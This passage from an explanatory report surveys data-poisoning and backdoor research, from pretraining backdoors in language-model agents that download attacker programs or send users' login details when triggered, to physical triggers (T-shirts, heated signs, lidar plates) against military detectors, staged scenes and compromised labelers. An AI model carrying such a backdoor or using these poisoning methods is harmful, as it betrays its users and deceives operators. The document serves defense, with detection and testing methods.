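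Producing gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour, and Anthropic says it's unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Further training also weakened the backdoors. For example, training on 100 examples of the correct behaviour cut the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Anthropic also says an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, which the experiment did not test.

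In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, one of two 2026 studies that tested more dangerous behaviour, Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models from scratch and then turned them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. When a file path contained a certain company's name, the backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program. The researchers put all the poison in the first stage of training, and the backdoor survived the clean training that followed. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. The figure was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, although all three were trained on the same amount of text.

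Hu and colleagues got those results by poisoning 0.1% of the training text. That is about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. At 0.0005%, close to the amount in the 250 documents, the attack on the largest model still worked some of the time. The type of trigger also mattered a great deal. When they used a string of rare characters instead of the file path, the success rate on the largest model was only 10.5%.

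### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

It's hard to tell from a dataset of fixed size whether the number of poisoned examples or their share matters, because doubling the number also doubles the share. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on one language model. The backdoor made an agent send a user's login details to an attacker once the date reached a chosen year.

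No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when the poisoned examples made up almost half of the data. Most runs with about 1,000 or more did. Near the boundary, the result depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with almost the same loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

The share of poisoned examples affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When they did, only 7 of 27 models stayed at or below 2%.

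The way a model learns a trigger probably explains both results. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to weaken its link with the adversary's answer. But they do contain ordinary features that also appear in the poisoned examples. For those features, the correct and false labels push the model toward different answers, so the outcome depends on how many examples carry each label.

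Work on general damage supports this. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the training text for several language models, without planting a backdoor, and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. Δ roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. Simple theory predicts a = 2, because a small share of poison moves the parameters in proportion to ε, and the loss, which is flat at its minimum, rises only with the square of that movement. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which they attribute to the rare examples in real data.

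Theoretical results differ on how the amount of poisoned data affects how well a model learns the trigger. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) reviews earlier proofs, some of which give better guarantees as the poisoned share grows, while others need only a fixed, large number of samples. In the simplified model of *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a larger poisoned share always makes the model learn the real features less well. It helps the model learn a faint trigger but can make it worse at learning a strong one.

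Even where the number of poisoned examples determines whether a model learns a backdoor, the number needed varies, from about 50 to about 1,000 in these experiments. In one test by Souly and colleagues, it rose from 20 to 90 when they lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the parameters.

The TNO experiment differs from the 250-document study in several ways that would make a backdoor harder to learn:

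- A language model that sees an unfamiliar phrase followed by gibberish has little reason to expect anything else. A detector that sees a patch in the corner and a tank in the middle has strong evidence for the correct answer.
- TNO's false labels contradicted the correct ones on the very features that distinguish a tank from a truck. The random tokens affected only the text after the trigger.
- TNO briefly fine-tuned models that could already recognise objects, whereas the language models learned everything, including the trigger, from scratch.

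### What the figures mean for the example detector

TNO's dataset had only 1,456 images, so its 30% poisoning rate meant at most 437 poisoned images. The example detector starts with 20,000 labeled images. If the percentage is what matters, an attacker would have to poison 6,000 of them, which would require control of a large part of the contractor's work, and the loss of accuracy would probably reveal the attack. If the number of poisoned images matters instead, as it does for language models, about 440 would be enough, or 2.2% of the total. TNO never changed the size of its dataset, so its results can't show which figure is closer.

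By contrast, 250 images would be 1.25% of the 20,000, and mislabeling that many would be unlikely to reduce accuracy noticeably. But a mislabeled image gives a model less to learn from than a poisoned document does. Each poisoned document contained between 400 and 900 random tokens, so 250 documents trained the model to predict roughly 160,000 of them. A mislabeled image provides only one false class for each vehicle in it. TNO's 20% rate came to as many as 291 images, and the attack still almost always failed.

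Neither number is therefore a safe threshold. At the 0.9% rate from *CIS-BA*, an adversary would need 180 images. *RPP* (2026), which studied models that assign one label to an image, found that attacks at a 0.3% rate succeeded more than 95% of the time when some classes were far rarer than others. At that rate, the adversary would need 60 images. A military dataset may well be similarly imbalanced, with thousands of cars and only a few dozen examples of some missile launcher.

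The developer would do better to measure the threshold directly. It could train test copies of the detector with a harmless trigger, vary the number of poisoned images and the amount of clean data separately, and compare each copy with one trained on the same false labels but no trigger. Until then, it shouldn't count on a larger dataset to dilute a few hundred bad images.

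## Triggers that work on real vehicles and real sensors

Many backdoor experiments, including TNO's, use triggers that researchers edit into digital images. A tank crew needs a physical trigger that the model still recognises after its image has passed through the air, the lens and the video link.

### What happens between the scene and the model

An object twice as far away covers a quarter as many pixels. A change in viewing angle squashes or hides a marking. Lighting alters its colours, and mud, rain or dust can cover it. Motion blurs the image, the sensor adds noise, and compression discards fine detail.

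Small changes in a trigger's position or brightness can stop it from working. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, planted a backdoor triggered by a square of 3 by 3 pixels. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%, and darkening it also cut the rate sharply. They then trained a second model on poisoned images they had randomly flipped and shrunk. Its backdoor still worked after the same changes to the trigger, and it also worked on a few printed images photographed from near and far, where the original backdoor failed.

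*Detector Collapse* (2024) tested fixed-pattern triggers in real scenes at distances of 1 to 5 metres and angles from 15° to 165°. Their success dropped significantly as distance and angle changed. A real basketball worked better than the fixed patterns, after the model had been trained to learn the general features of a basketball.

### Telling a field result from a simulation

Researchers call several different tests "physical". Some paste a picture of a real object into an image, some photograph a printout, and some put the real object in front of the sensor. Only the last kind of test includes everything that could stop the trigger from working.

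An evaluator should also ask how the trigger got into the training images. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, by Dao, Doan and Wong, compared models trained on pasted triggers with models trained on photographs of the real objects. In both cases the poisoned images had false labels and made up less than 0.3% of the data. The table shows how often each backdoor worked on real photographs after the researchers retrained the whole network.

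| Trigger | Trained on pasted triggers | Trained on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses on a face | 17.3% | 99.5% |
| Fake beard on a face | 59.5% | 100% |
| Tennis ball near a cat | 26.6% | 73.0% |
| Phone near a cat | 1.2% | 56.4% |

Other results favor the adversary more. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, a 2020 study of face recognition by Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, found that pasted sunglasses and bandanas worked about as well as real ones. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes a lane-detection backdoor that other researchers planted with edited images and triggered with real traffic cones. But Wenger and colleagues retrained only the last layers of their networks and poisoned up to 40% of the data, which probably explains much of the difference. When Dao, Doan and Wong retrained only the last layer, pasted sunglasses worked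 72.7% of the time.

The evidence suggests that backdoor attacks on object detectors work better with photographs of real triggers than with synthetic ones. According to Dunnett and colleagues, *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks with synthetic triggers carried over poorly to real traffic signs. Doan and colleagues then developed another method, and their videos show a detector labelling real cars as motorcycles. The next section covers the problem of getting photographs of a real trigger into an army's training data.

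A natural trigger can also make an attack look stronger than it is. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), the model mistook one volunteer in sunglasses for another person 26.2% of the time before the researchers had added any images of the trigger. They think this happened because the other person wore similar glasses in some training photos.

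### Visible light

Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with seven objects as triggers: coloured dots, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They collected 3,205 pictures, mislabelled some of the ones that showed a trigger, and trained three kinds of network. With 25% of the training data poisoned, every trigger except the earrings produced the false label at least 98% of the time on one network, VGG16. The earrings worked 69% of the time, and poisoning with them cut accuracy on ordinary photos from 100% to 92%.

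The earrings failed as a trigger because they hang at the edge of the face, and a face recognition model relies mainly on the middle. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the attack's success rate rose to 99%. When they moved the sunglasses off the face, the rate fell from 99% to 81%. A vehicle detector may also rely less on some parts of a vehicle than others, so a tester should try a suspicious marking in several places before dismissing it.

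Wenger and colleagues also added blur, compression and noise to the test photos. The sunglasses and bandana still worked as triggers even when these reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. Some of the smaller triggers became less effective as that accuracy fell. Poor video therefore doesn't reliably protect a detector, though the study simulated these faults and didn't use footage from a real video link.

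*Dangerous Cloak* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on object detectors in which the trigger was a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, bought online for about $3.50. The researchers took around 500 pictures of volunteers and drew a box around everyone except the person in the blue shirt. These pictures made up about 3% of the training data. The trained detectors ignored people wearing the shirt, including people who were not in the training pictures.

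The main test used 17 videos, shot from up to 10 metres away. Against YOLOv3, the shirt hid its wearer in 90.5% of frames indoors and 99.3% outdoors. The lowest rate, 82.9%, came from a video in which the wearer turned in a full circle, so the bear was sometimes out of sight. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. Patches from earlier evasion studies hid people between 17% and 64% of the time, but those tests used different footage and mostly an older detector.

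The same poisoned data mostly failed against Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. The success rate was usually below 5%, but it averaged as much as 94% when the researchers also controlled the training process. In a 2025 version of the study, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues report 78% success when the backdoor was in a pretrained model that the victim then adapted.

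A trigger can be a relationship between ordinary objects, which a tester who looks only for odd stickers would miss. *CIS-BA*, the attack that used a person under an umbrella, relied on the position of the two relative to each other. The adversary changed only the labels on 1,779 of 118,287 existing photos, not the images. In a video shot at 1 to 17 metres, the attack worked on at least 96% of frames, and it also worked in backlight and strong sun. *Phantom* describes another attack that uses interactions between objects and reports that it works in physical settings.

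The T-shirt and umbrella experiments used much shorter distances than those at which a reconnaissance drone works. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), which also used a printed T-shirt, found that the attack succeeded more often as the camera got closer. With the same lens, a 30-centimetre logo at 10 metres looks as large as a 6-metre one at 200 metres. A zoom lens would reduce the required size, but a trigger against drones would probably still have to be large, or consist of something large such as the arrangement of vehicles.

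The conditions that the T-shirt and umbrella researchers list as tested include distance, angle and light, but not rain, mud or dust.

### Thermal infrared

A thermal camera records heat as shades of grey, so a coloured sticker may be almost invisible to it. In *Physical Backdoor*, a paper from the 2024 CVPR computer vision conference, Yin, Lou and colleagues used a trigger that cost less than $5 to make, an electric heater attached to a signboard. They found that brightness in the thermal image rose roughly with the fourth power of temperature, which let them paste realistic grey blocks into the training images.

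One attack affected a car next to the sign, and the other affected every car within a certain distance of it. Depending on the false labels, the detector either missed the cars or misclassified them. In digital tests, the attacks worked much better when the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 2%.

The field tests used a thermal camera driven through a car park, as well as roadside filming there and at a junction. The attacks succeeded more than 96% of the time on average, which is good evidence that a thermal trigger can work outdoors. In the roadside tests, however, the sign stayed at one location and viewing angle, so those results are little evidence of whether the trigger would work from a drone circling overhead.

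The researchers could also turn the first attack on and off, or adjust the radius of the second, by changing the device's temperature. A crew could leave such a device cold until they needed it, and an inspector with an ordinary camera would see only a board. But the device needs power, and wind, rain or a hot engine nearby might push it out of the right temperature range.

### Lidar

Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. It also records how strongly each surface reflects them, which depends on the material. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) used as the trigger a metal plate of about 20 by 30 centimetres, coated with white titanium dioxide paint and disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign. They poisoned 15% of a public driving dataset with simulated versions of the plate, then tested models trained on it with about 500 samples recorded outdoors using the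 real plate.

The reported 93.5% success rate is an average over four models for an attack that shrinks the bounding box around a car. Making the car disappear worked 95.3% of the time on one lidar-only model, but 58.3% of the time on a model that combined lidar with a camera. With 5% of the data poisoned, the shrinking attack's success rate fell to between 65% and 70% on the two models tested.

Success rates varied widely with the material. On the combined model, the painted plate succeeded 95.9% of the time, copper 78.4% and aluminium 37.3%. Paper signs that looked similar to the eye succeeded between 46% and 51% of the time.

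Distance should also matter, because the laser points spread out. In the simulation, the number of points across the trigger is

n = s × w / d

where w is its width, d is its distance and s depends on the sensor. The same applies to its height, so doubling the distance leaves about a quarter of the points. Success was 100% at close range, 80% at medium range and 100% at far range, but Chaturvedi and colleagues don't give these ranges in metres, so it's hard to say where the weak spot lies. They also calculated that water would hardly affect the paint, because it repels water, but this was a derivation and not a test in the rain.

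### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes collected along the path of an aircraft or satellite, and it works at night and through cloud. In *CMo-IABA*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed a backdoor for models that classify SAR images. They tested it on MSTAR, a US Air Force collection of ground-target images, and on FUSAR-ship, a set of ship images from a Chinese satellite.

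Their trigger is a combination of pixels with random noise added. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, searches for a trigger that succeeds often and changes the image little. It measures the change as

√Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the original value of a pixel and x′ᵢ is its value with the trigger. The search also limits how far the model's ordinary accuracy can fall. Zeng and colleagues report that the result beat five earlier attacks, on six types of network, in both success rate and invisibility.

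Probably no real object could produce this trigger. Each SAR pixel combines the echoes from everything in a patch of ground. A metal reflector makes a bright spot that spills into neighbouring pixels and changes with the radar's direction. To reproduce faint noise in chosen pixels, an adversary would need to line up many small reflectors with the pixel grid of an image the other side had not yet taken.

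Zeng and colleagues altered existing images, and none of the research discussed here demonstrates a radar backdoor in the field. A single strong reflector might be a more practical trigger, but that would be a different attack and would need its own test.

### Accidental activation

An object that resembles the trigger can set off a backdoor. In a 2024 face recognition study by Dao and colleagues, objects resembling the fake beard trigger activated its backdoor 50.8% of the time, while objects resembling the sunglasses trigger activated theirs only 0.7% of the time. The two real triggers were about equally effective, at 98.7% and 97.5%.

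The attack was also meant to work for only one person. When other people wore the real trigger, the model misidentified them 12.5% of the time with the beard and 13.9% with the sunglasses. The researchers reduced these figures to 3.9% and 2.5% by adjusting the poisoned images, but lookalike beards still triggered the attack about as often. They point out that an adversary can't anticipate every similar object.

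In the umbrella experiment, people and umbrellas in the wrong position set off the backdoor in 0.5% to 3.9% of frames on average, and in 11% of frames in the worst case. Most of these errors came from positions that almost met the trigger's definition. The paper signs in the lidar experiment were probably also near matches, since they activated the backdoor about half the time without the special paint.

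Accidental activation makes it harder for an adversary to save a backdoor for an important moment. Suppose the example detector receives 2,000 images each week, and 20 of them show a vehicle with something that resembles the trigger. At the fake beard's rate, the detector would get about ten of them wrong every week, all with a similar object in view. At the sunglasses' rate, it would make one such mistake about every seven weeks, which nobody would notice. The adversary therefore needs a trigger that is rare on the battlefield and unlike anything common there, but that the model can still recognise from a distance.

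For the same reason, a tester doesn't always have to guess the exact trigger. Grouping the detector's mistakes by what else is in the picture may reveal a recurring object, and trying variations of it can then lead to the real trigger. This method won't find a trigger as specific as the sunglasses.

### A field test for the example detector

The developer needs a marking to test, which could be one that keeps appearing on missed vehicles or a harmless trigger the developer has planted in a test copy of the detector. The table shows roughly how many pixels a 1-metre square on a vehicle's roof would cover in a 640-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 60° field of view.

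| Range | Camera directly overhead | Looking down at 45° | Looking down at 20° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 11 × 11 | 11 × 8 | 11 × 4 |
| 100 m | 6 × 6 | 6 × 4 | 6 × 2 |
| 200 m | 3 × 3 | 3 × 2 | 3 × 1 |

The developer should test all nine combinations in high sun, under cloud and with a low sun behind the vehicle, for a total of 27 conditions. Three vehicles of the same type would be enough: one with the marking, one without it and one with a similar but harmless object. They should stand well apart, because a trigger like the heated sign can affect nearby vehicles. Five passes in each condition make 135 in total, with the marking moved between vehicles occasionally. The video should go through the drone's normal compression and chip. If the marking works in any condition, the developer can repeat that condition with mud, rain and a moving vehicle.

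Each pass should count as one result, however many frames it contains, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The 17 T-shirt videos, for example, contain about 11,400 frames but last only 190 seconds in total. Even five passes are a small sample, since a trigger that works on 45% of passes would have about a 5% chance of failing on all five.

A partial success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how errors cluster. Suppose the trigger hides a vehicle on a share p of looks, and the drone looks n times. If the looks are independent, the chance that the vehicle stays hidden throughout is pⁿ. But if the light or angle that fools the detector once is still there a moment later, it will probably fool it again. A simple model treats the looks as identical with probability r and as independent otherwise:

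chance of staying hidden = r × p + (1 − r) × pⁿ

Here r is also the correlation between any two looks. The results for ten looks are:

| Success per look | Independent (r = 0) | Partly correlated (r = 0.5) | Identical (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 11% | 45% | 80% |
| 95% | 60% | 77% | 95% |

A trigger that works half the time seems almost useless if the detector's looks at a vehicle are independent, but it could hide one vehicle in four for a whole pass if they are partly correlated. The developer can estimate the correlation by counting the passes in which the detector never found the marked vehicle. A drone crew gains little from ten more frames taken from the same position. A second pass from another direction, or a look through a thermal camera whose model was trained on different data, is more likely to reveal the vehicle.

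## Staging scenes for enemy sensors to collect

An adversary can get photographs of a real trigger into an army's training data by letting that army take them. An adversary who expects drones overhead can choose which vehicles to display, with which markings and where. If the army then trains on the footage, the adversary has poisoned the data without entering any of the army's systems. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) grades the access an attacker might have to training data, and the lowest grade is contributing one's own samples. Staging a scene requires even less access, because the victim's own camera produces the sample.

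Experiments support some of the steps, but none of the studies discussed below tested the whole sequence, from a staged scene to a military model that fails.

### Ordinary deception and staged training data

An inflatable tank works only if it misleads the analyst or detector when they see it. Staged training data takes effect later, through a model that the enemy trains on the recording. The vehicle in the recording can be real, and the most dependable version of the attack requires the annotator to identify it correctly.

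A single scene can both deceive the enemy immediately and corrupt its training data. A decoy that fools a drone crew may later enter the training set labelled "tank", and the detector then learns to report decoys as tanks. If the annotators recognise the decoy and label it correctly, the same footage improves the detector. Ordinary camouflage and decoys therefore already affect enemy training data, even when nobody planned it.

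Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, an article on the national security site Lawfare, argue that the spread of AI analysis makes corrupting the underlying data a possible military strategy, with serious implications for civilians who use data too. They note that the United States has used the Maven system for targeting decisions in its conflict with Iran, and that Russia, China and Israel are also adopting AI decision support. INSS, an Israeli security think tank, points out that poisoned data, unlike propaganda, can affect people who never see the original manipulation.

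Five years earlier, US Marine Corps officer Strom (2021) made a more tactical case in *Negative, suppression is VOID*, arguing that gunfire can't frighten a machine into taking cover, so troops will have to learn to deceive it. Strom compared data poisoning with evasion, but used simulated data and simple algorithms, so the results can't show whether a staged scene would work. In the Lieber Institute paper that advocates covert poisoning, Conti suggests that contaminated terrain data could make a reconnaissance model misread the battlefield, but doesn't test this either.

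### What has to happen to a staged scene

The other side has to record the scene, keep the footage, select it for training and label it as the adversary hopes, and do so often enough for the model to learn from it. The table tracks 440 occasions when the adversary shows a marked truck to the developer of the example detector. The percentages are invented, and each applies only to the sightings that remained after the previous step.

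| Condition | Assumed share | Sightings left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone records the truck | 50% | 220 | Drones in Ukraine film vehicles constantly, but the rate is unknown |
| The unit keeps the footage and sends it back | 20% | 44 | Units send back some footage, but how they choose it is unknown |
| The developer selects it for training | 50% | 22 | Inferred |
| The annotator labels it as hoped | 90% | 20 | Inferred |

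At ten frames per sighting, the adversary gets 200 images. An army could show the marking 440 times, particularly if it painted it on every truck it owned, but each showing exposes a real vehicle to possible enemy fire.

Whoever stages a scene probably has the least influence over which footage the enemy keeps and which images it selects for training. A unit has more reason to save footage of a rare missile launcher than of another truck on a road. A developer may also prefer images that the current detector gets wrong, and the detector probably already recognizes an ordinary truck with a marking on it.

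### How correct labels can teach something false

The adversary arranges the scene, but the side collecting the data labels it. A plan that needs false labels therefore depends on annotators making mistakes, such as labeling a decoy as a real tank or missing a well-hidden vehicle. A missed vehicle gets no bounding box, so it counts as background in training, which pushes the detector to ignore similar vehicles. These mistakes are hard to cause on demand.

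An adversary who stages scenes can count on correct labels more easily than on wrong ones. Suppose the trucks in the staged scenes have a white diamond on the roof and the tanks never do. The diamond then always appears with the label "truck", even though every label is correct. A model that learns this association might classify a tank as a truck once its crew paints a diamond on it. Until then, the association causes no visible errors, because the model classifies every truck with a diamond correctly. The adversary would have to worry about accidental activation only if a similar mark appeared on another type of vehicle.

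The model may not learn the diamond, however, because a truck with a diamond still looks like a truck. A partly trained detector already classifies it correctly, so the loss is low and the parameters hardly change. A false label would instead keep the loss high until the model learned a feature that predicts that label.

Dao and colleagues tested a close analogue of staging on a face recognition model. They added real, correctly labeled photographs of one person wearing sunglasses to the training data, then checked whether the model mistook a second person in sunglasses for the first. When the added photographs made up 10% of the first person's images, the attack worked 81.5% of the time on one of the five pairs tested and never on the other four. At 5%, it worked 35% of the time on that pair and never on the others.

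The successful pair was the one that the model already sometimes confused because of a natural trigger. Removing the training images that most resembled the trigger sharply reduced the effect. The experiment is good evidence that correctly labeled images can strengthen an association already in the data, but little evidence that they can easily create a new one. A diamond on a roof also hides much less of a truck than sunglasses hide of a face.

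Other clean-label attacks succeed much more often, but they rely on things that a staged scene can't provide. Dao and colleagues' strongest attack altered the pixels of the first person's photographs so that training on them had nearly the same effect as training on mislabeled pictures of the trigger. With 10% of that person's images altered, the attack worked at least 97% of the time on all five pairs. It worked only 10% to 36% of the time when the trigger was a tennis ball near a cat.

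*TransCAB* (2022) describes an attack on object detectors that succeeded more than 90% of the time with 0.14% of the data poisoned. Each poisoned image looks correctly annotated at full size, but when the training software shrinks it, a person in a particular T-shirt appears, sometimes with no bounding box. The attack requires someone to edit the image file after the camera has recorded it.

*Mirage* (2026) comes closer to staging. It describes a lidar attack that attaches a patch to an object and leaves the labels and bounding boxes unchanged, but it assumes the adversary can insert the poisoned samples into the dataset. *Narcissus* (2022) reports a clean-label attack that needs to poison 0.05% of the data or less and also works with a trigger placed in the physical world. Dao and colleagues object that the paper omits details of the physical test's design and data, and that the trigger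 pattern is conspicuous.

An adversary might also hide the truck's own features so that the model relies on the marking. According to Dao and colleagues, the first clean-label backdoor did this by digitally obscuring what made each object recognisable. Netting or dust could have a similar effect in a real scene. An annotator who has watched the truck drive up can still correctly label a later frame in which only the diamond is clear. The physical version is an inference from the digital result, but reviewers could look for frames whose labels depend on other frames.

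### When the background gives away the vehicle

A setting, like a marking, can create a false association. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a model on MSTAR, the US Air Force's collection of radar images of military vehicles, after blanking out the vehicle in every image. The model still identified the correct vehicle type out of ten 73.3% of the time from the surrounding ground, compared with 10% for guessing. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) attribute this unplanned association to similarities between the training and test images in ground texture and in how strongly the vehicles stand out from the ground.

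A newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, has the same flaw. It contains radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types in five settings, including a factory and woodland. With the vehicle blanked out, a model still identified its type 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The standard split assigns images to training and testing at random, so the model may partly have recognised the spots where particular vehicles stood. A test set drawn from the same sites wouldn't reveal that a model was relying on the background.

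When Shaya tested models in settings absent from the training data, the background lowered their accuracy. Models given the whole image were right 22.8% of the time, compared with 30.8% for models given only the vehicle. But the vehicle-only models had scored 94.7% in the settings they were trained on, so most of the drop had causes other than the background. A model pretrained on radar images relied on the background even more than one pretrained on photographs.

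An adversary who always parked one type of vehicle on the same kind of ground might therefore weaken the other side's model by later moving the vehicles to different ground. The idea that anyone could exploit this deliberately is an inference. These models only had to name a vehicle in a small image centred on or near it. A detector that searches a whole video frame may behave differently.

An army can also shape the data an enemy collects by keeping a vehicle out of sight. Shaya trained models on radar images taken at some downward angles and tested them at others. Accuracy was 22.4% when the test angle was 45° away from any in the training data. When most vehicle types had training images from the test angle and a few did not, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, and the models mistook most of them for the types that had such images. An army might get the same result by hiding one type of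 vehicle from steep views and leaving the rest in the open. This would need no markings or repeated showings, and armies already try to hide their most valuable vehicles.

### 200 staged images in the example detector

The 200 images from the table would make up 10% of one week's intake of 2,000 but equal only 1% of the base set of 20,000.

When the labels are correct, the staged images' share of the affected class probably matters more than either figure, which is how Dao and colleagues measured their poisoning rate. If 4,000 of the base images show trucks, 200 staged ones would make up just under 5% of the truck images. At that rate, the sunglasses worked about a third of the time on the one favourable pair of people and never on the others. If the base set had only 150 images of a certain missile launcher, 200 staged ones would make up 57% of the total, and the adversary would largely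 decide what the model learned about launchers. The developer should therefore check rare classes most closely, even though an adversary would be reluctant to expose launchers to enemy drones.

The 200 images also come from only 20 sightings. If the developer removes near-duplicate frames, which is sensible anyway, the adversary may be left with 20 images.

### Checking for staged scenes

The developer can group frames into sightings, then count how often each marking and type of ground occurs with each class. Suppose 40% of the vehicles in the footage are trucks. If three separate sightings of a diamond marking are all trucks, that could easily be chance, since the probability is about 6%. The probability that 20 separate sightings would all be trucks by chance is about one in 90 million.

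A strong association can arise without staging. Fuel trucks carry hazard signs for good reason, and *Natural Backdoor Datasets* found that public image collections already contain objects that appear together often enough to serve as triggers once someone changes the labels. Comparing sites, dates and sensors can help distinguish real practice from staging. If an army really paints diamonds on its trucks, they should also appear on wrecks, in rear areas and in images from sensors it didn't expect. If the diamonds appear only on exposed roads in good light, or only within the same fortnight, that is a reason to hold the images back from training. An adversary could defeat this comparison by painting every truck, at some expense. A thermal camera might still help, because a painted marking may barely show up in its images.

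For settings, Shaya recommends the same two tests that exposed the problem in the radar collections. In the first, the developer trains one copy of the model with the vehicles blanked out and another with everything else blanked out. If the copy trained without vehicles does well, it is using the background to get the answer. In the second, the developer tests the model on sites absent from the training data.

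Comparing labels with pictures won't expose this kind of staging, because the labels are correct. The developer needs information that the adversary didn't arrange, such as a captured vehicle, an intercepted message or a later view of the same place. If 10% of a week's sightings are staged, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If 1% are staged, the sample has to be about 300. The follow-up may also fail to recognise a staged scene. If it exposes only one in five, the weekly sample for the 10% case has to grow from 29 to about 150, which may be more than an intelligence staff can investigate during a war.

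A developer who can't tell whether the association was planted deliberately can still break it. The simplest way is to remove the suspect images. If the truck images are too valuable to remove, the developer can paint diamonds on a few captured tanks, photograph them and add the pictures to the training set with correct labels.

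## Mislabeled data and compromised contractors

An adversary who controls an annotator, a supervisor or the labeling software can choose labels directly, without staging a scene. How hard that is depends on who does the labeling, and armed forces have used labelers ranging from staff eligible for security clearances to anonymous gig workers.

### Who labels military images

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, runs a labeling contract called Sequoia. It is worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years, and NGA (2024) called it the agency's largest labeling effort to date. Among other things, it supplies labels for Maven, a programme that uses AI to find and track objects in surveillance imagery.

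NGA awarded the contract in September 2025 to Enabled Intelligence, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). This is the same Virginia company that was set to train drone AI on footage from Ukraine. Its job advertisement *Geospatial AI Data Annotator* requires annotators to be US citizens eligible for a top-secret clearance and offers $20 to $24, presumably per hour. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract* lists BAE Systems, Vantor, Whiteboard Federal and unnamed "others" as partners on the contract.

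Maven's early labeling was much more open. The Intercept (2019) reported that in October 2017 Google, then working on the programme, sent satellite images to the crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower. The people who labeled them didn't know they were working for Google or the military. CrowdFlower had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia, though The Intercept did not report that any of them handled the Maven images. Hiding the client's identity makes it harder for a hostile worker to find a military project, but someone who recognises what is in the images can still exploit the project.

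Crowdsourced work has also reached the US military through subcontracts. Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) describes $17 million of military contracts that Appen, an Australian company with a worldwide gig workforce, held between 2005 and 2020. The contracts were for language data, not imagery, and even some of Appen's managers didn't know what the data was for.

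Software can also suggest labels. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) describes training YOLO detectors on labels from a model that handles images and text, while filtering out unreliable labels. In military work, people often check the machine's output. The head of Enabled Intelligence told Axios (*Neurodivergent workers' AI edge*, 2024) that people label satellite images of fighter jets and later check whether the trained model identifies the jets correctly. Checking is faster than labeling from scratch, but someone who has just approved hundreds of correct answers may also approve a wrong one.

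### What disagreements between annotators reveal

Developers can give the same image to several annotators and compare their answers. A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Low agreement doesn't prove sabotage, because it can also come from an ambiguous task, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) points out. Fu, Liu and colleagues write in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) that some honest mistakes are unavoidable in radar images, because reading the images takes expert knowledge and the vehicles don't identify themselves.

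Random labeling is easier to spot. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes a project on political opinion in which eight crowd workers labeled each Reddit post. Agreement in the first two large batches was 0.746 and 0.710, well below the expected 0.7975, because several prolific workers who had passed the platform's standard quality checks weren't reading the posts. The researchers then measured how often each worker matched the majority of the other seven, and removed the labels of anyone who did so less than 25% of the time.

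That threshold would miss someone who mislabels only missile launchers. If launchers make up less than 1% of the images, this annotator still matches the majority on about 99% of them. A confusion matrix for each annotator, which counts how often they gave each label to each type of vehicle, would reveal the pattern.

| Cause | Agreement between annotators | Performance of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
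| Honest error | Lower on lookalike vehicles and poor images, for nearly everyone | Worse on the lookalikes |
| Random sabotage | Lower overall, because a few people disagree with everyone on every class | Worse on many classes, with rare ones often most at risk |
| Targeted relabeling | Almost unchanged overall, but a few people disagree with the rest on one class | Worse on that class, with most errors going to the same wrong label |

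Even honest annotators may mistake a rare launcher for a common truck more often than the reverse, so a one-sided pattern of errors is weak evidence of sabotage. The pattern is more suspicious if a few annotators make that error far more often than colleagues who see similar images.

### How much random error a detector tolerates

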